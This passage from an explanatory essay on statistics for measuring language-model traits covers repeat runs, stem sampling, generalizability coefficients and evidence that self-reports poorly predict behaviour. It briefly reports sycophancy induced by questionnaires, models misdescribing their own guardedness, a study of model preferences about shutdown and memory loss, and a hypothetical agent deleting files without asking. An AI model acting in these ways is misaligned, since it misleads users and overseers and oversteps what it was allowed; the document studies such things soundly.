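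| 20 | 1 | 30 | 0.0020 | 0.0100 | 0.0003 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 0.058 |
| 40 | 15 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.045 |

The sampling term is the same in every row because the total number of outputs is the same. The last design is more precise than the earlier one with 6,000 outputs and uses a tenth of the computation. However, writing 40 good stems takes more work than running 20 stems again, so the design that uses the least computation may not take the least effort overall.

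The formula leaves out interactions. A template with the phrase "the first thing that comes to mind" might make endings about parties more sociable and endings about work less so. Such interactions add a term d/(S × T), where d is their variance. If d accounts for 0.05 of the 0.20 that we attributed to sampling, the standard error rises to 0.121 for the first design and 0.059 for the second. It stays at 0.045 for the third because each prompt runs only once, so d and c have the same divisor. If an LLM judge scores the endings, the choice of judge adds further terms.

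### When the stems count as a fixed set

The formula includes the term a/S when the stems represent a larger set that the researcher could have used, and omits it when the claim is only about these particular stems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the second case with a driving test whose questions are published, so a learner needs to know only those questions.

A published personality inventory can be a fixed set in this sense. A researcher who compares a model's score with human averages on the same 44 items doesn't need to ask how the model would have scored on other items. Likewise, a researcher who studies "We are" and "They are" can treat those two stems as fixed if the conclusions are only about them, and not about whether the model favours ingroups in general.

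With the stems fixed, the standard error of the second design in the table falls from 0.058 to 0.037. The first design's falls only from 0.111 to 0.102, because it still depends on a single template. If we fixed the templates too, the design with 6,000 outputs would have a standard error of 0.006, close to the figure calculated by treating every output as independent. The calculation that assumes independence is therefore roughly right for a claim about exactly these prompts, but researchers seldom want to make such a narrow claim.

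### Calculating the error from the data

The simplest safe method is to average all the outputs for each stem, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages. Twenty stems give 20 averages, however many times the model ran.

In Didenko and colleagues' study, models at temperature zero answered almost identically on every run. The typical model's intraclass correlation (the share of the variance that lies between scenarios) was 0.985. With n runs per scenario and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations is the total number divided by 1 + ρ(n − 1). For 30 runs, this divisor is 29.6, so the typical model's thousands of answers were worth about 227 independent ones, roughly one per scenario.

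Didenko and colleagues found that 11 of the 22 differences between English and Russian were significant after correction for multiple tests when they treated each answer as independent, but none were significant when they first averaged the answers by scenario.

Stems can also come in related groups, such as paraphrases, that tend to score high or low together. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of answers in the same group. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The Developmental Sentence Completion Test has two stems for each of ten situations, so it's safer to treat its 20 stems as ten groups.

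Grouping by stem misses the error from the templates when every stem uses the same ten templates. A set of templates that happens to produce high scores raises all the stem averages together and leaves the spread between them unchanged. In the example with 6,000 outputs, the spread of the stem averages would give a standard error of 0.045 instead of 0.055. To include the template error, the researcher can calculate a second standard error from the template averages and take the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. This counts the sampling term twice, but that term is usually small, and a slightly wide interval is safer than one that is too narrow.

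Collecting more items makes this omission worse. Messing had three LLM judges score pairs of chatbot answers with five prompts each, and took the average over all judges and prompts as the target value. With 100 pairs, the 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained this target about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt.

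A bootstrap uses repeated resampling for a similar purpose. The researcher draws 20 stems at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps all the outputs for each stem together. They recalculate the score for each of a few thousand such draws and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval includes the error from the templates only if each draw resamples them too. The bootstrap is less trustworthy for measures of agreement than for averages. In Didenko and colleagues' study, two of the 12 bootstrap intervals for Kendall's W didn't contain the value calculated from the full data, because resampling adds noise that tends to lower agreement.

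Standard errors based on the central limit theorem are also too small with only 20 to 40 stems. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that they usually understate uncertainty dramatically when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In an extreme case, a model gives no hostile endings to 20 stems and the calculated standard error is zero, although another 20 stems might well produce some. Multiplying the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96, as the t-distribution requires for 20 stems, usually widens the confidence interval a little, but in this case the interval still has zero width.

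### Comparing two models

If two models complete the same stems, the researcher should calculate the difference for each stem and then the standard error of those differences. Stems that produce sociable endings from both models no longer add to the error. Miller gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference δ between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

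n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences between the models across items, σ² is each model's sampling variance for one answer, and K is the number of answers per item. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for both models and correlate at 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Miller uses 1/9 for ω² because of an arithmetic error. In his main example, which has no sampling variance, this raises the number of items needed from about 727 to 969. The table gives the smallest difference that a study could reliably detect, in percentage points.

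| Stems | 1 run each | 10 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 21 | 18 |
| 100 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 200 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

Running 100 stems once each detects the same difference as running 20 stems an unlimited number of times. The first ten runs per stem provide nearly all the benefit of repeats. These figures ignore variation between templates, so they are somewhat optimistic for claims beyond one wording.

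### Estimating the components with a pilot

Generalizability theory provides a method for estimating a, b and c. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people. It treats each score as a sample from all the measurements that someone could have taken, and each condition that varies, such as the stem, template or judge, as a source of variance.

The researcher first runs a pilot study that crosses the conditions, for example ten stems in five templates with three runs of each combination, and fits a mixed-effects model to divide the variance of the scores among stems, templates, their interaction and sampling noise. The researcher then puts these estimates into a formula like the one for V and compares the designs that the budget allows. The pilot needs at least two runs per prompt to separate sampling noise from the interaction between stem and template. A study with one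 pass per model, such as the comparison on the Developmental Sentence Completion Test, can't separate the two.

The same components give a generalizability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences between whatever the study compares. In the simplest case, with n runs of each prompt,

G = B / (B + W/n),

where B is the variance between prompts and W is the variance between runs of one prompt. Setting G to 0.80, a common standard, gives n = 4W/B. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes this rule in place of a fixed number of runs, and applies it to how many brands chatbots name in their recommendations. For 250 different questions put to three models, one run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, put to Gemini, the rule gave 56 runs, because the versions produced almost the same average. The estimate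 was so uncertain that the data were compatible with no number of runs being enough. (An earlier version of the study recommended fixed numbers, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data.)

A low coefficient for paraphrases is a problem if the researcher wants to show that one paraphrase scores higher than another. It is acceptable if the researcher wants to average over them, since it may only mean that the wording made little difference.

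Coefficients based on a few conditions can be almost uninformative. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with over 60,000 scored answers. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval was wide despite the many answers because four benchmarks provide little information about how much benchmarks in general differ.

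### What recent studies measured

Haase and colleagues ran ten prompts 100 times on each of 12 models and scored the answers for originality and for the number of ideas. The table compares their results with Żatuchin's, and each row breaks down the variance of single answers.

| Score | Between models, prompts and their combinations | Between runs of the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Originality of ideas | 89% | 11% |
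| Number of ideas | 66% | 34% |
| Brands named, 250 different questions | 84% | 16% |
| Brands named, five versions of one question | 7% | 93% |

Repeated runs account for between 11% and 93% of the variance, so no single figure can replace a pilot. The 11% for originality probably understates the noise in sentence completion. Answers contained about 48 ideas on average, and averaging over them to get the originality score removed much of the randomness, whereas a completion is only one sentence. Some prompts also went beyond rewording the task and told the model to adopt a creative persona or avoid generic ideas, which helps explain why prompts alone accounted for 36% of the variance in originality.

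Messing broke down the variance of an average score rather than of single answers. In ratings of whether 141 chatbot answers were safe, the choice of LLM judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

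On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance and the prompt terms only 2.7%. But the prompts' share depends on which prompts are included. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, because many of the answers to it were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

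Hung (2026), *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, comes closest to the subject of values and traits. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations, using five methods that included forced choices and stated exchange rates, and ran each combination five times. Three models gave too few usable scores for the main analysis. For the other five, the order in which a model ranked the outcomes had a generalizability coefficient of 0.348 across methods. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods, while unlimited repeats of the same five would raise the coefficient only to about 0.41 by Hung's formula. The methods differed far more than paraphrases do, and five models is a small sample, but this is a clear case in which more repeats would make the results for the chosen methods more precise without showing whether the rankings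 hold under other methods.

### Repeats against other uses of the budget

Varying the input also worked better than repeating it in direct comparisons at equal cost. In Messing's simulations on MMLU with a fixed number of calls, asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added new questions first and new prompts once the questions ran out. Counterbalancing also beat repeated sampling in the earlier experiment with GPT-4 as a judge. Didenko and colleagues report a larger gain for ChatGPT in the same experiment, from 55.6% to 58.7% agreement with human judges. Both comparisons used tasks with a correct answer or a human verdict, so the size of the gain may differ for questions about values, but the formula for V leads to the same recommendation.

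Hu and colleagues' method for chat models comes close to this because the random web sentences in their prompts varied the context between repeats. They gave base models bare stems without this variation, so the thousand or more sentences per stem provided very precise measurements of those particular stems only.

Intervals based only on repeated runs can make models look more different than they are. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents whose published intervals reflect only variation across repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Those intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. After Messing allowed for differences between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

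### When repeats are worth paying for

Repeats help most when two similar models answer the same items, because most of the differences between items then cancel out, leaving mostly sampling noise. In Wang's analysis of 500 maths problems, the standard error from sampling was about twice the error from the choice of problems. For two training runs that started from the same model, tested on software tasks, the sampling error was about six times the error from the choice of tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task there would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. A researcher who compares a chat model with a slightly retrained version of itself will therefore probably need repeats as well as many stems. The open-source testing framework Inspect has a setting for repeats, called epochs, and according to Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals*, it calculates the standard errors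 correctly.

Claims about a single prompt also require repeated runs. Żatuchin simulated a comparison of two prompts on one model with a large difference between them, meaning that a random answer to the first prompt would score higher than a random answer to the second about 47 percentage points more often than the reverse. Five runs of each prompt detected this difference less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs, and detecting a medium-sized difference that often took 30 or more.

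Running each prompt several times also shows how the answers are distributed. A model that always rates an item 3 has the same average as one that rates it 1 half the time and 5 the other half, but users would get very different answers from them. With only one run per prompt, researchers can't tell whether answers differ because the model varies between runs or because it consistently answers each prompt differently from the others.

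Rare completions need the most runs. If a model gives a hostile ending to "They are" 1% of the time, 30 runs have a 26% chance of producing at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 runs. If 100 runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A researcher who set the temperature to zero to reduce the number of runs would probably never see a hostile ending.

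## Checking the measurement against what the model does

A model's score can stay the same across runs and templates and still not predict how the model behaves when people use it. For example, a chat model may rate "I check my work" at 5 every time, whether or not it does. Adding repeats and templates can't expose this problem, because they only produce more answers of the same kind.

Martorell and Bianchi found that over ten turns of conversation, models' ratings of their own wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while measures of those states taken from the models' activations fell. A rating was more closely related to the measure of its own state than to the measures of the other three states in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Activations aren't behaviour, but the same two checks apply to behaviour. A sociability score should predict sociable behaviour, and predict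 it better than it predicts, say, cautious behaviour.

### Setting up the test

The researcher should choose the behaviour before seeing any scores. Conscientiousness could plausibly show up in the length of a model's answers, the number of tests it writes for its code or how often it admits a mistake. Someone who tries ten unrelated behaviours at the usual 5% threshold has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" link even if no real link exists.

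The behaviour should come from a separate session, because a model that can see its questionnaire answers may act to match them. Whoever scores the behaviour shouldn't know the questionnaire results. A countable outcome, such as whether an agent deleted a file without asking, is better still because it needs little interpretation.

The researcher then has to decide what to correlate across. A correlation across models shows whether the models that score higher on a trait also display it more. A correlation across conditions, such as different system prompts, shows whether one model's behaviour changes along with its score. A correlation across traits shows whether a model's traits rank in the same order on the test as in its behaviour. These correlations can differ. A prompt that asks for a sociable character may make two models score higher on sociability and behave more sociably, but that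 doesn't show which of them is more sociable without the prompt.

Comparisons across models usually include too few models. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals around an observed correlation of 0.40. The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose standard error is 1/√(n − 3) for n models.

| Models | 95% interval around 0.40 |
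|---|---|
| 8 | −0.42 to 0.86 |
| 11 | −0.26 to 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |

With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one. Running each model thousands of times makes its score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. The uncertainty is even greater than the sample size implies, because models from the same developer share training data and methods and so aren't independent.

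### Self-descriptions of 25 models

Most studies of this question have used personality tests written for people, so a mismatch could just mean that human traits describe models badly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested this explanation with 300 new items about language model behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

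Contreras used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, and kept 100 items measuring five factors. The instrument is excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the factors reappeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts that invited the relevant behaviours without requiring them, and collected five replies to each from every model. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies. Three LLM judges rated the full set, except that no judge rated replies from its own company's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

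| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate relationship on average. The intervals for single factors are much wider, such as −0.21 to 0.46 for responsiveness.

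The failure on guardedness is the most informative, because people and LLM judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity was the one factor on which self-report appeared to match behaviour. Self-reports correlated at 0.40 with human ratings of verbosity. Those ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the expected correlation to about 0.56, so the observed value was 71% of the maximum. But the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), and was only slightly better at predicting how often models offered further help (0.35). Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, so verbosity is a good candidate for a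 follow-up study but not yet an established exception.

The responsiveness row suggests that validating a questionnaire with LLM judges can overstate its validity. The self-report scale correlated at 0.53 with the models' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was significant at p = 0.04, but the p-value was not corrected for the other tests, so the result needs replication.

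Twenty prompts are also a small sample of behaviour, and the self-report results depended on the format. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with multiple-choice scenarios, the two sets of model rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

### Questionnaires and replies to everyday queries

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examines how traits and values rank within each of eight open-weight models. Its behavioural measure uses *Value Portrait*, a collection of 104 real queries with five written replies each. Ratings from 681 people had already linked many of the replies to values or traits. For each model, the study averaged the log-probabilities of the replies linked to each value or trait, then ranked the averages.

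| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two values questionnaires (40 and 21 items) | 0.74 |
| Two Big Five questionnaires (44 and 10 items) | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and values questionnaires | 0.31 and 0.28 |
| Reply probabilities and Big Five questionnaires | 0.26 and 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other far better than with the replies. This difference was significant across the eight models for both values and traits, and it remained so after correction for the length of the replies. Results for single models are less reliable. On the shorter Big Five questionnaire, the correlation with the replies was 0.90 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.80 for Gemma 3 27B, but rankings of just five traits often correlate strongly by chance, so these figures mean little.

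The replies may measure something the questionnaires were never meant to predict, so the study checked the link in people. It found that people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they said were close to their own thinking. This only partly answers the objection, because saying that a reply resembles your thinking is still a self-report and doesn't show that the questionnaires predict what people would write.

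The study also tested why questionnaire answers look so consistent, using 84 items rewritten to hide what they measure. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. For the Big Five items, the trait that an item measured explained 49% of the variation in item scores with the original wording and 24% with the new wording, against about 9% expected by chance. The drop for values was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and not statistically significant. At least for personality, some of the consistency that researchers take for a stable trait comes from models recognising related items.

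The gap widened when a prompt told models to answer as a particular character, such as an elderly or a right-wing person. Their answers to the longer values questionnaire generally shifted in the direction expected from European survey data, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means no relation. For the reply probabilities, the average was −0.03. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that the models played these characters quite well.

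These are still probabilities of prewritten replies rather than free text. *STONIC* used free text and found almost no agreement with a questionnaire either, though its two tasks had no situations in common.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict specific acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which are about a specific act in a specific setting. For example, they ask a model whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it is cautious.

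The study measured risk-taking in 11 models with a card game, sycophancy with a conformity test, honesty with a test of how well models report and update their confidence, and implicit bias with a word-association test. For each model, it varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, then correlated the model's answers to the questions with its behaviour on the tasks across about 54 conditions. The models answered the questions and did the tasks either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table gives the average correlation for the questions that best fit each task.

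| Task | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within a session, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. No Big Five trait averaged above 0.07 on any of these tasks. But the specific questions no longer predicted sycophancy when the questionnaire was not in the conversation.

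The models' answers about sycophancy remained fairly similar across the two set-ups (0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour did not (−0.02). In Qwen 235B, the behaviour almost completely reversed. Kocielnik and colleagues explain this as priming: a questionnaire that asks a model to evaluate a policy, such as going along with others, leads it to adopt that policy. The questionnaire was therefore partly causing the behaviour that it seemed to predict. (The comparison is between behaviour with and without a questionnaire in view, so it doesn't show how stable sycophancy would be across two ordinary conversations.)

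With the tasks pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour across sessions. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more consistent between sessions but didn't restore the link for any of the other nine models.

The results for honesty are encouraging, though Kocielnik and colleagues call them provisional because the design didn't allow one of their checks. The implicit bias result is harder to interpret. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showed more of them. The researchers count this as support for their theory because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal, but the theory is hard to refute if it can fit a strong correlation in either direction. Including this task lowers the same-session average from 0.40 to 0.25.

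All these correlations are within single models. They don't show that a model with a higher honesty score is more honest than another model.

### The favourable evidence

The best-known positive result comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), which gave personality tests to 18 models and compared scores with behaviour in four of the largest. Each of the four received 2,250 prompts, which combined one of 50 short biographies with an instruction to show one of the Big Five traits at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. Under the same prompts, the models completed a 300-item test and wrote social media posts. Separate software for inferring personality from text then rated the posts.

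Test scores and ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. Much of the design is sound, because the behaviour was free text, the posts were written outside the test conversation, and the scoring was independent.

However, the prompts set the level of the trait in both tasks. If two measures have nothing in common except a shared cause, their correlation is roughly the product of their correlations with that cause. Suppose the prompted level correlates at 0.90 with the test score and at 0.75 with the personality in the posts. The two would then correlate at about 0.68 even if the test contained no other information about the model. The study's own figures aren't far from these. Prompted levels correlated above 0.80 with test scores in nearly all the models tested, and between 0.68 and 0.82 with the posts, depending on the model. (The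 study calculated these figures over different sets of prompts from the 0.67, so the comparison is only approximate.)

Serapio-García and colleagues therefore show that a test can check whether a model is following an instruction to play a sociable character, but not that the test can tell two uninstructed models apart, which Contreras tried and mostly failed to do. The failure with demographic characters doesn't directly contradict their result either, because "extremely talkative" describes how to write, whereas "aged over 80" leaves the model to infer which values should change.

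The study also found that two Big Five questionnaires, which should give similar results, correlated at around zero in the base versions of Llama 2. *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the peer-reviewed version, therefore claims reliable and valid measurement only for some models under specific prompts.

### Does sentence completion predict better?

Sentence completion could avoid some of these problems, because a stem needn't ask the model to describe itself. But the claim that it is more valid rests mostly on argument, and the few relevant tests have given conflicting results.

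The most direct check gave a discouraging result. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) gave seven chat or instruction-tuned models stems such as "accountant is" for 40 occupations, and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "his") or female ("she", "her"). They then had the same models write about people in those occupations, in bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users and exercises for English learners, and counted the pronouns.

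Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter version was the least biased on the stems by both measures. It was the least biased in only two of the six comparisons with the writing tasks, which is the number expected from picking one of the three models at random. The pattern was similar in the other family, Flan-PaLM.

These models are old, and three sizes of one model are too few for a precise test. The stem is also ungrammatical and the scoring ignores everything after the first word, so a better stem might predict bias more accurately. But the models' ranking also differed between writing tasks. If a model can be the least biased in bedtime stories but not in language exercises, no single stem can predict both rankings. Lum and colleagues conclude in the 2025 version that there may not yet be evidence to justify treating standard bias benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world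 bias.

*RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers placed a word in a neutral phrase about associated words and measured how strongly the model favoured pleasant words over unpleasant ones as the continuation. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, this measure correlated at 0.73 with the model's own pleasantness ratings of 399 words. In the other two models, the base version of Mistral 7B and GPT-2, it predicted how each model would classify the sentiment of film reviews, with F1 scores above 0.74, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

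So the probability of a continuation can predict a different kind of output from the same model. But the researchers compared a fixed list of continuations, which makes the task closer to filling a blank from a list of options than to completing an open-ended sentence. The outputs they predicted were ratings and labels, much like questionnaire answers. The correlation is also across words within a model, so it shows that Mistral treats "pleasant" words consistently, but not that the measure can identify which of several models will be unkind to users.

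### Similar text and actual decisions

A researcher might instead show that a model's completions resemble what it writes in conversation. For example, Hu and colleagues found the same difference between "we" and "they" in real chatbot conversations, though they pooled the results across models. Such a resemblance is worthwhile evidence, but weaker than a correct prediction of a model's decision.

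A model's sentence completions and chat replies can share a style that has nothing to do with the trait being measured. A model trained to sound warm will sound warm in both, and a classifier that labels politeness as kindness will make that error in both. The completions would then match the chat replies, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model is kind.

A model's description of its behaviour can also differ from what it does. Suppose a model completes "When an instruction is unclear, I" with "ask for clarification" in 90% of runs, and gives much the same answer in conversation. That agreement doesn't show what the model will do as an agent when someone gives it access to their files and a vague request to tidy them up. If it deletes files without asking in half of the trials, the completions were a poor guide to how it acts as an agent.

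To turn this example into a proper test, a researcher would collect completions of several stems about unclear instructions from at least 50 models, and give the same models a Likert item such as "I ask when instructions are unclear". In separate sessions, each model would then receive a set of ambiguous file-management tasks, and the software would log whether the model asked before deleting anything. The stems would have an advantage only if the completions predicted this behaviour better than the Likert ratings did.

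Even 50 models might not be enough to settle that comparison. With 25 models, Contreras needed a gap as large as 0.53 versus 0.18 to reach p = 0.04, and the real difference between two formats may well be smaller. Testing one model under many system prompts is easier, but it reintroduces the problem of a shared cause. The researcher should leave out any prompt that mentions asking questions or taking care, because it would directly change both the completions and the behaviour.
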